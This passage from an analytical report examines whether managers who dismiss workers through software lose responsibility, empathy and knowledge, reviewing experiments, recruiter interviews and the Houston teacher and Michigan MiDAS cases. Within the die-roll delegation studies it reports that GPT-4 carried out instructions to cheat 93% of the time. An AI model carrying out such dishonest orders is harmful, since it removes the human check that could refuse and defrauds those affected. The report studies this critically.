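Experiments partly support her. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) cites earlier work in which people blamed whoever carried out a decision instead of whoever had made it. But *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) summarises studies in which people found less fault with a human who monitored an AI than with a human who worked alone. If that holds for dismissals, Maya's colleagues would blame her less than if she had drawn up the list herself. Neither group of studies tested someone approving a list of dismissals.

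### Outrage at a biased algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested reactions to unfair hiring. In their main comparison, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. In the initial screening, either an HR specialist or an algorithm gave women systematically lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' outrage averaged 73 when the specialist had discriminated and 61 when the algorithm had.

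That is an effect size of d = 0.42, so the averages differed by 0.42 of the typical spread in people's answers. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had read about the specialist would be more outraged about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Bigman and colleagues repeated the test with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population and found a smaller effect, d = 0.26, which lowers the 62% to about 57%. Three other versions with gender, race or age discrimination gave effects between 0.34 and 0.46, and a small one with 122 people gave 0.80.

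The effect is probably real but modest. An average of 61 out of 100 is still a lot of outrage. Across their eight main studies, Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold the organisation responsible or legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. An employer might welcome that, but praise fell too, so it would also get less credit if its algorithm reduced inequality.

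Bigman and colleagues found that participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and that this statistically accounted for their milder reaction. But in four studies with 1,252 people, reported in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results don't come from rival laboratories. People's view of an algorithm's motives may depend on how researchers describe it, or on what has recently been in the news. If people come to think of algorithms as prejudiced, the advantage for employers could shrink or disappear.

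The motive explanation also makes no clear prediction about dismissals like Ruth's. A program that doesn't account for heavy pet food has no prejudice against her, but Grant may have none either. If nobody suspects a bad motive, replacing the manager with software may do little to reduce anger.

### Do people use machines to escape blame?

Feier and colleagues studied punishment with real money. They gave ten visual puzzles to 149 people at a German university. Each person then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's bonus. For some the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that performed as well as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4, depending on the choice and its outcome. The table gives the average adjustments, which were all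 increases.

| What the chooser did | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Used own answers (person available as delegate) | €2.03 | €0.73 |
| Delegated to a person | €2.09 | €0.83 |
| Used own answers (algorithm available as delegate) | €2.38 | €0.85 |
| Delegated to an algorithm | €2.70 | €1.30 |

After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to an algorithm received about 44 cents more than people who had relied on themselves (p = 0.04). Delegating to a person made only a 10-cent difference, which could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment in a way that human delegates do not.

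The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. Feier and colleagues report no direct test of the 44 cents against the 10 cents, which they would need to show that an algorithm protects people better than a human delegate does. A rough calculation from their published figures gives p of about 0.2, so the difference could well be chance. People who delegated to the algorithm also received 32 cents more after a good outcome. That gap was not significant either, but participants may have just approved of using the algorithm.

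The choosers showed little sign of looking for protection. When they could delegate to an algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% when they could delegate to a person, and this difference could also be due to chance. They mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to let the delegate's answers count instead.

Maasland and Weißmüller asked more directly whether people hand over unpleasant personnel decisions to an algorithm. They had 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany imagine being the chief information officer of a large company and predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Half the participants learned that the company would promote engineers who scored above a threshold, and half that it would dismiss engineers who scored below one. Before starting, each participant could choose to use an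 algorithm's predictions instead of their own.

Of the participants deciding on dismissals, 25% handed the task to the algorithm, compared with 21% of those deciding on promotions. A gap of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.37). When Maasland and Weißmüller adjusted for participants' confidence in human and machine forecasts, the estimate shifted towards less delegation of dismissals, but this was not significant either. Experience with the algorithm mattered more. Only 15% of those who had watched it make ten predictions, and seen its mistakes, used it, compared with 30% of those who hadn't. Its errors were on average slightly smaller than the participants' own.

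This experiment gives no good evidence that people use software to avoid the burden of dismissing someone. But with 288 participants it could have missed a moderate effect, and half of the people who started did not finish. Nobody lost a job, and participants had no reason to fear blame. A manager who has to face the dismissed employee has a much stronger motive to shift responsibility to a score. Maasland and Weißmüller also measured only the choice to delegate, not how responsible people felt afterwards.

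### Cheating through a machine

The clearest evidence that delegation changes people's behaviour comes from 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, participants saw a die roll, reported the result, and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine do it. Köbis and colleagues varied how participants instructed the machine.

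| How the participant reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | about half |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Participants who used rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a two. Those who chose examples had to pick the records of an honest player, an occasional cheat or a complete cheat. Those who set a goal only had to move a control along a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit". They never had to mention lying, and could tell themselves that the machine had worked out the details. Cheating rose even when participants had no choice but to delegate, so dishonest people's preference for delegating can't explain the whole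 result.

Part of the fall from 75% to 12–16% may come from the scale itself. If only the "maximize accuracy" end counted as honest, a person who moved one step away from it counted as dishonest, even if they saw that step as a harmless compromise and might never have written a false rule. But a vague instruction could cause trouble at work in the same way, because a manager can ask for a reasonable-sounding balance without thinking through what the software will do to achieve it.

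A rule that dismisses people who took medical leave would look terrible written down, and most executives planning layoffs would refuse to write it. But an executive could instead ask a program to favour "recent output" over long service. The program might select many of the same people, because they produced less while they were away. Someone should check for that result, even though nobody asked for it.

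The die-roll studies can show that people will use a machine to seek a dishonest gain they would not seek directly, and that the form of the instruction matters. Köbis told Scientific American that participants faced "a temptation to break a rule for profit". A dismissal often involves no such temptation. Grant earns nothing extra if he dismisses Ruth, and his likely failing is carelessness, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment also had no equivalent of Ruth, since no one's livelihood depended on the reported roll. The studies most closely resemble the case of an employer who already wants to dismiss someone for a bad reason, such as their support for a union, and would like the decision to come from a neutral-looking system.

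Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". This is a reasonable interpretation of the honesty rates, but they don't measure how responsible participants felt. Participants may have felt fully responsible and still cheated because using a machine made it less embarrassing.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether people and language models would carry out dishonest orders. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, human assistants complied 42% of the time and the language model GPT-4 93%. The models in these tests were old by late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, an improper dismissal order used to need several people to carry it out, any of whom could object. Software can remove that check even if the person giving the order is as scrupulous as before.

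### The interface as a moral buffer

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can act as a moral buffer that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do through it. She distinguishes this from moral disengagement, the ways people switch off self-reproach for harm they take part in. The buffer is a feature of the tool, and it can make disengagement easier. Cummings was writing mainly about medical devices and weapons, such as missiles that an operator can redirect in flight from a thousand miles away.

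People tend to put in less effort in a group than alone, because each can leave the task to the others. Cummings suggests that an operator may treat the computer as a member of the group and leave some of the responsibility to it. Grant might approve a name because the program has already checked it, while head office relies on the program because Grant will check the name too. She recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision. Adding another approval is a common instinct, but it could leave everyone feeling that somebody else is checking.

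Cummings did not test whether interfaces have this effect, but she reports a related experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). In flight simulations, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation bias errors and performed better overall. This supports the link between feeling accountable and checking in the critics' feedback loop. An employer could apply the finding at little expense by having Maya explain a sample of her approvals to someone who knows the workers.

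In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. After the last round, the participants rated how responsible they felt.

Faas and colleagues found that people with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Limiting people's options improved their decisions only when it left a single action, so the group that performed best also felt least responsible. They conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

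If Grant rejects a name, that person stays employed. This looks like a meaningful choice, so he might keep his sense of responsibility despite the Monday list. In the drone task, by contrast, rejecting every action could not save the drone, and participants chose that option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Grant's position would be more like theirs if head office required 20 dismissals whatever he thought, or questioned him whenever he rejected a name.

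A sense of responsibility can also be misplaced. Faas and colleagues designed the final round so that every action led to a crash, then asked about responsibility. Participants with several actions to choose from may have felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. An interface that gives Maya a choice without the information she needs to make it could likewise make her feel guilty about Daniel without protecting him.

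The evidence on whether software weakens people's sense of responsibility is mixed. Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people divided money between themselves and others, sharing the decision with either a machine or another person. Participants' feelings of responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two cases. Sharing a decision with software may therefore weaken people's sense of responsibility no more than sharing it with a colleague does.

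### Does the feeling fade with use?

Critics say that managers gradually stop feeling responsible, which is a claim about change over months or years. None of the studies reported here shows such a change. Köbis and colleagues compared people who instructed a machine in different ways, and Maasland and Weißmüller recorded a single choice. Faas and colleagues had participants make ten decisions but asked about responsibility only once, at the end, so the answers cannot show whether it declined from round to round.

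A researcher could test whether managers come to feel less responsible by using the same before-and-after comparison that would reveal a loss of skill, asking them how responsible they felt for particular dismissals. Their answers alone would not be enough, because managers know what they are supposed to say. The researcher could also record whether managers still open the employee's file or meet the employee.

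Even a clear decline in how responsible a manager feels would need careful interpretation, because the manager's actual control may also have changed. If head office starts overturning Grant's rejections in his second year, he will probably feel less responsible for the names on the list, and that feeling will be accurate because he has less control over them.

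## Does deciding through software weaken empathy for the person affected?

Grant, the invented warehouse manager, could accept full responsibility for dismissing Ruth and still feel nothing for her. Critics think this is more likely when he never has to sit across a table from her. Testing that claim requires different evidence from the studies of blame and guilt, because the claim is about his feelings for another person.

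### The argument from pity

Suppose Grant has to tell Ruth in person. She comes to his office with a sore back and asks what she is supposed to tell her son. Grant meant to dismiss her, but he feels sorry for her and starts to wonder whether he is right. He may ask about the past four weeks, hear about the pet food and tear up the letter. Or he may learn nothing new and give her another month anyway. If the program sends the letter, they never meet, and nothing prompts him to reconsider.

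Donoghue and Vieira (2022), in *Horrible bosses*, base their version of this argument on the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought people had a "natural sense of pity" that made them hate to see others suffer. Donoghue and Vieira accept that some human managers lack compassion, but say that software always does. They say it makes no allowance for a childcare emergency or for someone who is slow because they are still learning the job. They studied Amazon Flex couriers, whose appeals mostly went to a bot.

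An employer can write some compassion into a program. For example, it could leave new starters out of the ranking for eight weeks, even those the manager disliked. But somebody has to think of each allowance in advance, whereas a person can feel pity in response to something nobody expected. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of a soldier who may lawfully attack an enemy but sees him bathing or enjoying the sunshine. They argue that things that matter can stop people who are not looking for them.

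Rousseau also knew that people could silence pity without a machine. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), he describes a philosopher who hears a murder under his window, covers his ears and reasons with himself until he no longer feels for the victim. The psychologist Albert Bandura later described a similar process in ordinary people, which he called moral disengagement. They give the harm a milder name, keep its effects out of sight, or stop seeing the victim as a person. The Monday list makes all three easy for Grant, who completes a "performance review", doesn't see Ruth read the letter, and knows her as row 14.

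The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral skill needs practice, and that people can lose it over time when technology removes the occasions for practising. This loss is known as moral deskilling. For example, a manager who has given bad news fifty times may have learned to notice when someone is holding back an explanation, which a manager who has only approved letters has had no chance to learn.

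If software dismisses people with no manager involved, nobody is there to feel pity, so critics can make their point without psychological evidence. The argument is harder to make when software only advises the manager, because Grant still decides and could still walk to Ruth's aisle. Critics then have to show that contact with workers affects managers' decisions and that the software weakens this effect.

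### Does seeing the person change the decision?

Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiments of the 1960s provide evidence that people are less willing to harm someone who is physically near. An experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake, whenever he answered wrongly. Each version had only 40 participants, but obedience fell steeply as the man got closer. When he was in another room, 65% of participants continued to the strongest shock, compared with 40% when he was in the same room and 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate.

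But this applies to the Monday list only by analogy. Milgram varied how close participants were to the victim, and no software gave them recommendations. They were also under orders, while Grant is at least supposed to decide for himself. And almost a third of participants continued even when they had to touch the man, so physical contact doesn't always stop people from causing harm.

UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes how Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys measured leniency in managers who had software to help them. They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. An algorithm recommended either a high or a low rating, and the managers could use it or rely on their own judgement. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended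 a low one. Their reluctance to use the low rating was associated with concern about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed.

The result supports part of the argument from pity, since a relationship seems to make managers more lenient even when the employee is imaginary. But it counts against the idea that showing managers a score on a screen is enough to remove that leniency, because many disregarded the score when it was harsh. They were free to do so, and an employer who made the score binding might get a different result.

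These managers may have felt no pity. Someone who avoids giving a low rating because they dread an argument is protecting themselves, and might be just as lenient towards an employee they dislike. Self-protection would also disappear more completely than pity if software took over the meeting. Grant could still imagine Ruth's distress when he read her name, but he would no longer have an awkward conversation to fear.

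Lin and colleagues also tested ways of getting managers to accept low ratings. Letting them adjust the final score made no difference. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use of the low-rating algorithm to 63%, about the same as for high ratings. The researchers found that this made managers feel they understood how the algorithm worked. From an employer's point of view, this corrects a bias, but a critic might worry that employers could use the same technique to make managers comfortable with harsh decisions. Some managers may also have used the weights to raise the score, which would be another form of leniency.

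None of this separates the effect of the software from the effect of the missing conversation. The Monday list adds a ranking and removes Grant's reason to meet Ruth. Researchers could test the two separately by giving a ranking to half of a group of managers, then having half of the managers with a ranking and half of those without one meet the worker before deciding. If only the meeting affected their decisions, an employer could keep the software and bring back the meeting.

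### Feeling like a number

There is more research on the people whom software judges. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) tested whether people find a personnel decision less fair when an algorithm makes it. Participants read about a decision process and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings from three of their five studies.

| Participants | What they read about | People decide | Algorithm decides |
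|---|---|---|---|
| 199 online workers | A company laying off or promoting half its staff | 4.92 | 4.21 |
| 1,654 university employees | A new process for layoffs, promotions and pay | 3.52 | 3.35 |
| 197 students | Performance reviews that could lead to dismissal | 4.35 | 3.87 |

The online workers thought the algorithm would consider more factors than managers would, about 7.5 compared with 6. But they expected it to give less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude towards clients. That expectation statistically accounted for at least part of the difference in fairness. The students were more likely to feel that an algorithm would reduce them to a number, even though they had read that it would also analyse a video in which employees explained their year. The algorithm's disadvantage did not differ significantly between layoffs and promotions.

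The university study is the most realistic, because the employees knew that changes to personnel practices were coming. It also found the smallest effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the human team would give the higher fairness rating only about 53% of the time. Newman and colleagues also varied whether the process emphasised numbers, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as potential for growth. Emphasising numbers lowered fairness ratings by 0.28 points, while using an algorithm lowered them by 0.17. Ruth might therefore resent a human manager who looked only at her items per hour about as much as she resents the program.

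In another study, 189 people rated ways of setting bonuses. On average, they rated processes led by an algorithm as less fair than processes led by people. One of the algorithm-led processes let staff adjust the results by up to 10%. A person's signature on an automated decision may do little to convince the person affected that someone considered their case.

Konjen (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* that relying too much on numbers can erode the relationships that hold a workplace together, partly because scores miss work such as mentoring. The argument is conceptual and presents no data, but experiments on helping offer some support. Granulo and Caprioli (2024) report five studies with 3,153 participants in *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*. They found that people were less motivated to help others when algorithms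 did management tasks, which they attribute to people seeing others more as objects.

In TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), researchers paid about 1,000 online gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. They randomly assigned each worker to be guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person, then asked the workers to give advice to others doing the task. Workers under the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and the advice they gave was of lower quality. Their slogans were about as good as the other group's, so an employer who measured only output would have missed the difference.

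The researchers also surveyed transport and logistics workers and found that those managed by algorithms were less willing to help. Regular social contact at work seemed to protect against this. In another experiment, which used written scenarios, the effect appeared when the task was evaluating performance but not when it was scheduling. It persisted when a human manager evaluated performance with an algorithm's help, which is how the Monday list works.

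Neither group of researchers measured what a manager feels towards someone they might dismiss. A worker can feel treated as a number even when the manager worries about them. The helping studies would apply more directly to Grant if head office also scored him, because he would then be in the same position as the gig workers. But withholding advice from strangers online is very different from dismissing someone he knows. Workers may not always react badly to software, since *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes the experiments on this as contradictory.

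People also treat others as objects for reasons other than software. In *Human "Resources"?*, Belmi and Schroeder ran seven studies with 2,712 participants and found that people do this more at work than elsewhere. They attribute this to the habit of weighing costs and benefits. A manager with a paper list of salaries might therefore see staff as objects too. If Belmi and Schroeder are right, software could make this worse by putting a cost or a score beside every name, but managers would still have the habit without it.

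### Managers who already keep their distance

Many managers protected themselves from feeling too much long before software could help them do it. Andrew Molinsky and Joshua Margolis use the term "necessary evils" for tasks in which professionals harm someone to produce a beneficial result. Their paper *Necessary Evils and Interpersonal Sensitivity in Organizations* (2005) focuses on how hard such tasks are for the people who perform them. Their later paper *Navigating The Bind of Necessary Evils* (2008) examines how these people manage to treat those they harm with sensitivity. Some detach themselves, while others stay emotionally involved. Judith Clair and Ronald Dufresne found that many employees carrying out a downsizing also distanced themselves from what they were doing.

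This weakens the contrast between a compassionate manager and cold software. If Grant would have read from a script and avoided Ruth's eyes, she loses less when a program takes over. But managers' need to protect themselves by detaching suggests that they do feel something in these meetings. O'Reilly's *Don't pretend you can always control your emotions*, a popular summary of Margolis and Molinsky's work, tells managers that they can't always disengage from a layoff and can only control how they deal with it.

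A bigger problem for the argument is that pity may come too late. In a large layoff, executives often settle the names before anyone meets the employees, and the manager who breaks the news may have no power to change the decision. A meeting at that stage can make the dismissal kinder without making it less likely. Pity can save Ruth's job only if Grant meets her before he decides, or at least knows that he will have to face her afterwards. The managers in Lin and colleagues' experiment seem to have been influenced in advance, since they worried about a relationship with someone they had never met.

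Removing the meeting may also spare the manager some distress, which is a benefit, but it removes a chance to help. In an exploratory paper described by the University of Victoria, Rick Cotton and co-authors propose that people cope better with such tasks when they feel they have helped someone. In a meeting, Grant could offer Ruth a reference or tell her about a job in another warehouse. An automatic message could include a link to job advertisements, but Grant would not feel that he had done anything for her.

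### Whom pity helps

Pity is also an uneven guide to who deserves another chance. Grant sees Ruth every day and knows about her son, but he has never met the slow picker on the night shift, who may have three children and work in a more difficult aisle. He may also find it easier to imagine the troubles of someone whose background resembles his own. If head office insists on 20 dismissals, sparing one person means dismissing another, probably someone he knows less well. The ranking at least applies the same measure to everyone, even if it is a bad one.

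Leniency can also harm the person who receives it. UNSW Business School reports that 60–70% of employees typically get one of the top two performance ratings, however well they perform. Humphreys points out that a poor performer can continue under a supportive manager without getting help to improve, until a new manager arrives and judges them more harshly.

The value of Grant's pity depends on what he does with it. Suppose that four of the 20 names on the list are mistakes. If he feels sorry for five people and spares them regardless of the facts, he will on average save one of the four, along with four people who were listed correctly. If he instead asks all 20 what went wrong and finds three of the four mistakes, he can spare just those three, preventing more wrongful dismissals while being less lenient. The strongest argument for keeping the meeting is therefore that it may lead a manager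 to ask questions. An employer could get some of that benefit even from an unsentimental manager by requiring a conversation before any dismissal.

### Could managers become more humane instead?

Wood and Rebera raise the possibility that people who hand technical tasks to software could develop humane skills instead, and cite Vallor's work in support. They treat judgement as a limited supply that tiredness and stress deplete. In their main example, a military commander should by default not use an opaque system, one whose workings its users can't follow, and should delegate to it only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before her most important decisions. They imagine a meter of judgement running from 100 to 0. A commander who has delegated tasks and ends the day well above zero has delegated too much, and should think about how to do better next time.

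Someone who followed this rule would keep practising, because they would delegate only as an exception. Grant can't follow it, since head office sends him the list every Monday whether he is exhausted or not. Wood and Rebera also admit that they have no sure way to stop people from always delegating the same task. In a warehouse that task could easily be dismissal, because managers most want to avoid it. Their paper is a philosophical argument and reports no data on whether anyone's humane skills have grown. The opposite claim, that managers lose compassion as they stop practising it, rests on an analogy with other skills, and the evidence that those skills fade is mixed.

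Software could at least give Grant time to practise. If the program saves him four hours a week of going through records, he could spend 12 minutes talking with each of the 20 people on the list, which may be more than he managed before. But head office could instead use that time to put him in charge of another 400 pickers.

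## Do the people in charge still know how the decision was reached?

Suppose Ruth, the invented warehouse picker, appeals against her dismissal, and a tribunal asks her manager, Grant, how he reached his decision. He might answer that a program combined forty measurements and ranked her near the bottom, and that he can't explain how it works. Because he knows he relied on the program, the tribunal can ask the employer or the supplier to explain it.

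Grant might instead sincerely answer that he decided by himself. He read a summary of Ruth's record, compared it with the warehouse's standards and asked her a list of questions. But a chatbot wrote the summary, the standards and the questions. He doesn't know what role the software played, and the tribunal has no reason to look into it.

An employer can also end up with nobody who could make the decision without the software. This nearly happened at the accounting firm where some staff no longer knew which steps their work involved. It can happen even when the software follows simple rules. Publishing those rules would help a manager explain a score, but the employer would still need someone who could notice when a score is wrong.

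### Recruiters who felt in control

The best evidence that people misjudge the software's role comes from hiring. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports on interviews with 22 US recruiters between September and December 2025. All had used generative AI in hiring, most often ChatGPT. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers encouraged participants to reconstruct their most recent hire.

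The recruiters overwhelmingly said that they made the decisions. One director of recruitment with 27 years' experience insisted that his team didn't use AI for "real decisions in hiring". He also described how Google's Gemini transcribed the team's conversation with the hiring manager and sorted it into themes. The team then used AI to produce the interview questions and the criteria for scoring candidates from this material. He said they didn't have to do much beyond that.

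Other recruiters let AI do the first sorting of applicants. One senior recruiter used an agent that approved about 15% of them, and she said she could "almost blindly" move those people on to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent only did what she told it. Choosing its instructions did give her real control, but she would only discover its mistakes among the people it approved, since she had no reason to meet the rest. She had stopped checking, as critics expect managers to do, but she still felt fully responsible, while critics expect managers to feel less responsible as well.

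Software also shaped what recruiters knew about the candidates they did meet. One recruiter used a tool that recorded and transcribed interviews, asked it to summarise the answers, and put the summary in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. The full transcript was available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read it. If Ruth mentioned the pet food once in a long meeting and the summary left it out, a manager who relied on the summary would not find out about it.

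In the clearest example of lost knowledge, the director's team scored candidates with an AI-written rubric that nobody had checked properly. Someone later asked whether the interviewers should have covered one of its items, and the director replied that the item should never have been there. Nobody had noticed it, about seventh on the list. Surati and colleagues report that the item led the team to rank candidates inappropriately.

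Generative AI has been called an "invisible architect" of hiring because it produces the criteria and information that people then use to decide. Recruiters have always borrowed job descriptions and questions from colleagues and handbooks. But a colleague can usually explain why she included an item, whereas nobody had chosen the seventh item on the director's rubric.

The interviews also don't show that the software changed who got a job. To test that, researchers could give recruiters the same recorded job interview with different AI summaries, then compare their choices and ask what had influenced them.

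The interviews also don't prove that the recruiters were unaware of the software's role. Many employers tell staff that a person must make the final decision, and a recruiter who knows this may play down the software when talking to a researcher. Surati and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by wording their questions so that AI use seemed normal, but some recruiters who seemed unaware of the software's role may still have been playing it down out of tact.

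### Losing and gaining skill with the same tool

Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters were losing skill, and thought the problem was particularly severe among junior staff. One recruiter with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared being unable to do her job without it. When the interviewer asked which tasks she shouldn't give it, she couldn't think of any. A more experienced colleague might at least remember doing the work without ChatGPT.

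Another recruiter used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand. She described herself as "just reading from a prompter" and thought she would know much more if someone had trained her. The chief executive of one company said going through a résumé by hand was like reading a book, and that she wasn't going to do it.

Not all of these cases show lost skill. The chief executive may still be able to read a résumé, and the director's team may have missed the rubric item through carelessness. The junior recruiter may never have learned to work without ChatGPT. Only two participants reported two years' experience or less, and six gave no figure, so the comparison between junior and senior staff is very weak.

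Some recruiters learned from the software. One asked ChatGPT to write spreadsheet formulas and explain why they failed, and can now do a common type of lookup by herself. The recruiter who compared herself to someone reading from a prompter also asked AI to explain technologies in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates who might hang up if she mispronounced a name. She gained some knowledge of the field this way, though less than she could have.

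Many participants had little choice about using the tools. One said her company had set every department a goal of using AI to be more productive, and another said the company was asking them to use it. Recruiters also felt pressure from applicants, who were using AI to send more applications and tailor their résumés to the job description. Some came to distrust any résumé that looked perfect. Several then fell back on "gut instinct" or "vibe checks", which are at least as hard to explain to a rejected candidate as a score.

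The sample was small and self-selected. Surati and colleagues wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and found the other three through acquaintances and referrals. They excluded recruiters who had not used generative AI in hiring, and three participants withheld details because of company policy. Each person described their work at only one point in time, so we can't tell from the interviews how much anyone's skill had changed. Still, the accounts show how a recruiter can honestly claim to have made a decision while relying on criteria and summaries that nobody checked.

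### The Houston teachers

The Houston school district couldn't verify the scores it used against its own teachers. Between 2011 and 2015, it rated them with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model gave each teacher a "value-added" score by comparing how much their students improved in standardised tests with the average improvement across the state.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained how the score became a rating. Dividing the estimate of a teacher's effect by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) gave an index, which was split into five bands. If a teacher's students improved by three points less than expected and the standard error was 1.5, the index would be −2.0, which counted as "below" average. A standard error of 1.4 would make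 the index about −2.1, which counted as "well below".

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on progress towards that goal. But only between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, so schools kept most of them. The scores didn't decide every case, even though the district wanted them to count heavily.

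The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Judge Stephen Smith found that a teacher facing dismissal had no way to check that SAS had calculated the score correctly. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would.

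Even if someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. Changing one teacher's information meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district. Smith wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility" because the rerun could change everyone else's results.

Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples were destroyed before the controllers could have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. He thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are a widely accepted way to detect a substance, while experts still disputed whether value-added scores measured good teaching.

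Smith allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to continue, without holding a trial or finding that any particular score was wrong. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. A score could therefore be a rational measure and still be an unfair basis for dismissal, because the teacher had no way to check it.

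The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their own ratings of classroom teaching with the scores. The district denied this, and Smith found that the evidence conflicted. If the teachers were right, the people in charge may have badly misunderstood how much the scores mattered. In 2014–15, student performance officially made up 30% of a teacher's appraisal and classroom teaching made up 50%. If supervisors copied the score into the classroom rating, the score would have determined 80% of the appraisal. A principal who saw the two ratings agree might have taken this as confirmation that the score was accurate.

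Education Week (2017) reported that the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. Private employers could not face the same claim, because the constitutional right to due process that the teachers relied on applies only to government.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

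From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. These people had already lost their jobs, so this is not a case of automated dismissal, but it has a much fuller public record than any of the dismissal cases.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* opinion of December 2020 describes the process:

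1. The system compared claims with wages reported by employers and looked for discrepancies.
2. It automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If no reply arrived in time, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to this finding, even if the person said that they had not meant to give false information.
4. It sent out notices demanding repayment and a penalty.
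5. If the person neither appealed nor paid, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. She had not answered a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account almost a year after her benefits ended.

Some of the discrepancies came from the crude method of spreading wages evenly across a quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. This method would show him earning $500 in every week that he claimed. The agency found that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 every week for about three months.

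MiDAS was simple enough for people to follow. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied "logic trees", branching sets of fixed rules that the agency itself had supplied. Anyone who read them could have seen that failing to reply counted as fraud.

The state later reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. The table gives the results from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

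| How the agency reached the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those it reviewed. Many accounts give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Dale (2023), the agency's director, still used that figure in a letter seven years later. The 85% figure is better for automatic findings because it comes from the completed review.

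The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. It had an interest in saying so, but its account is consistent with how the system worked, since MiDAS could not judge intent. An honest mistake should have led to a request for repayment, not a penalty several times larger.

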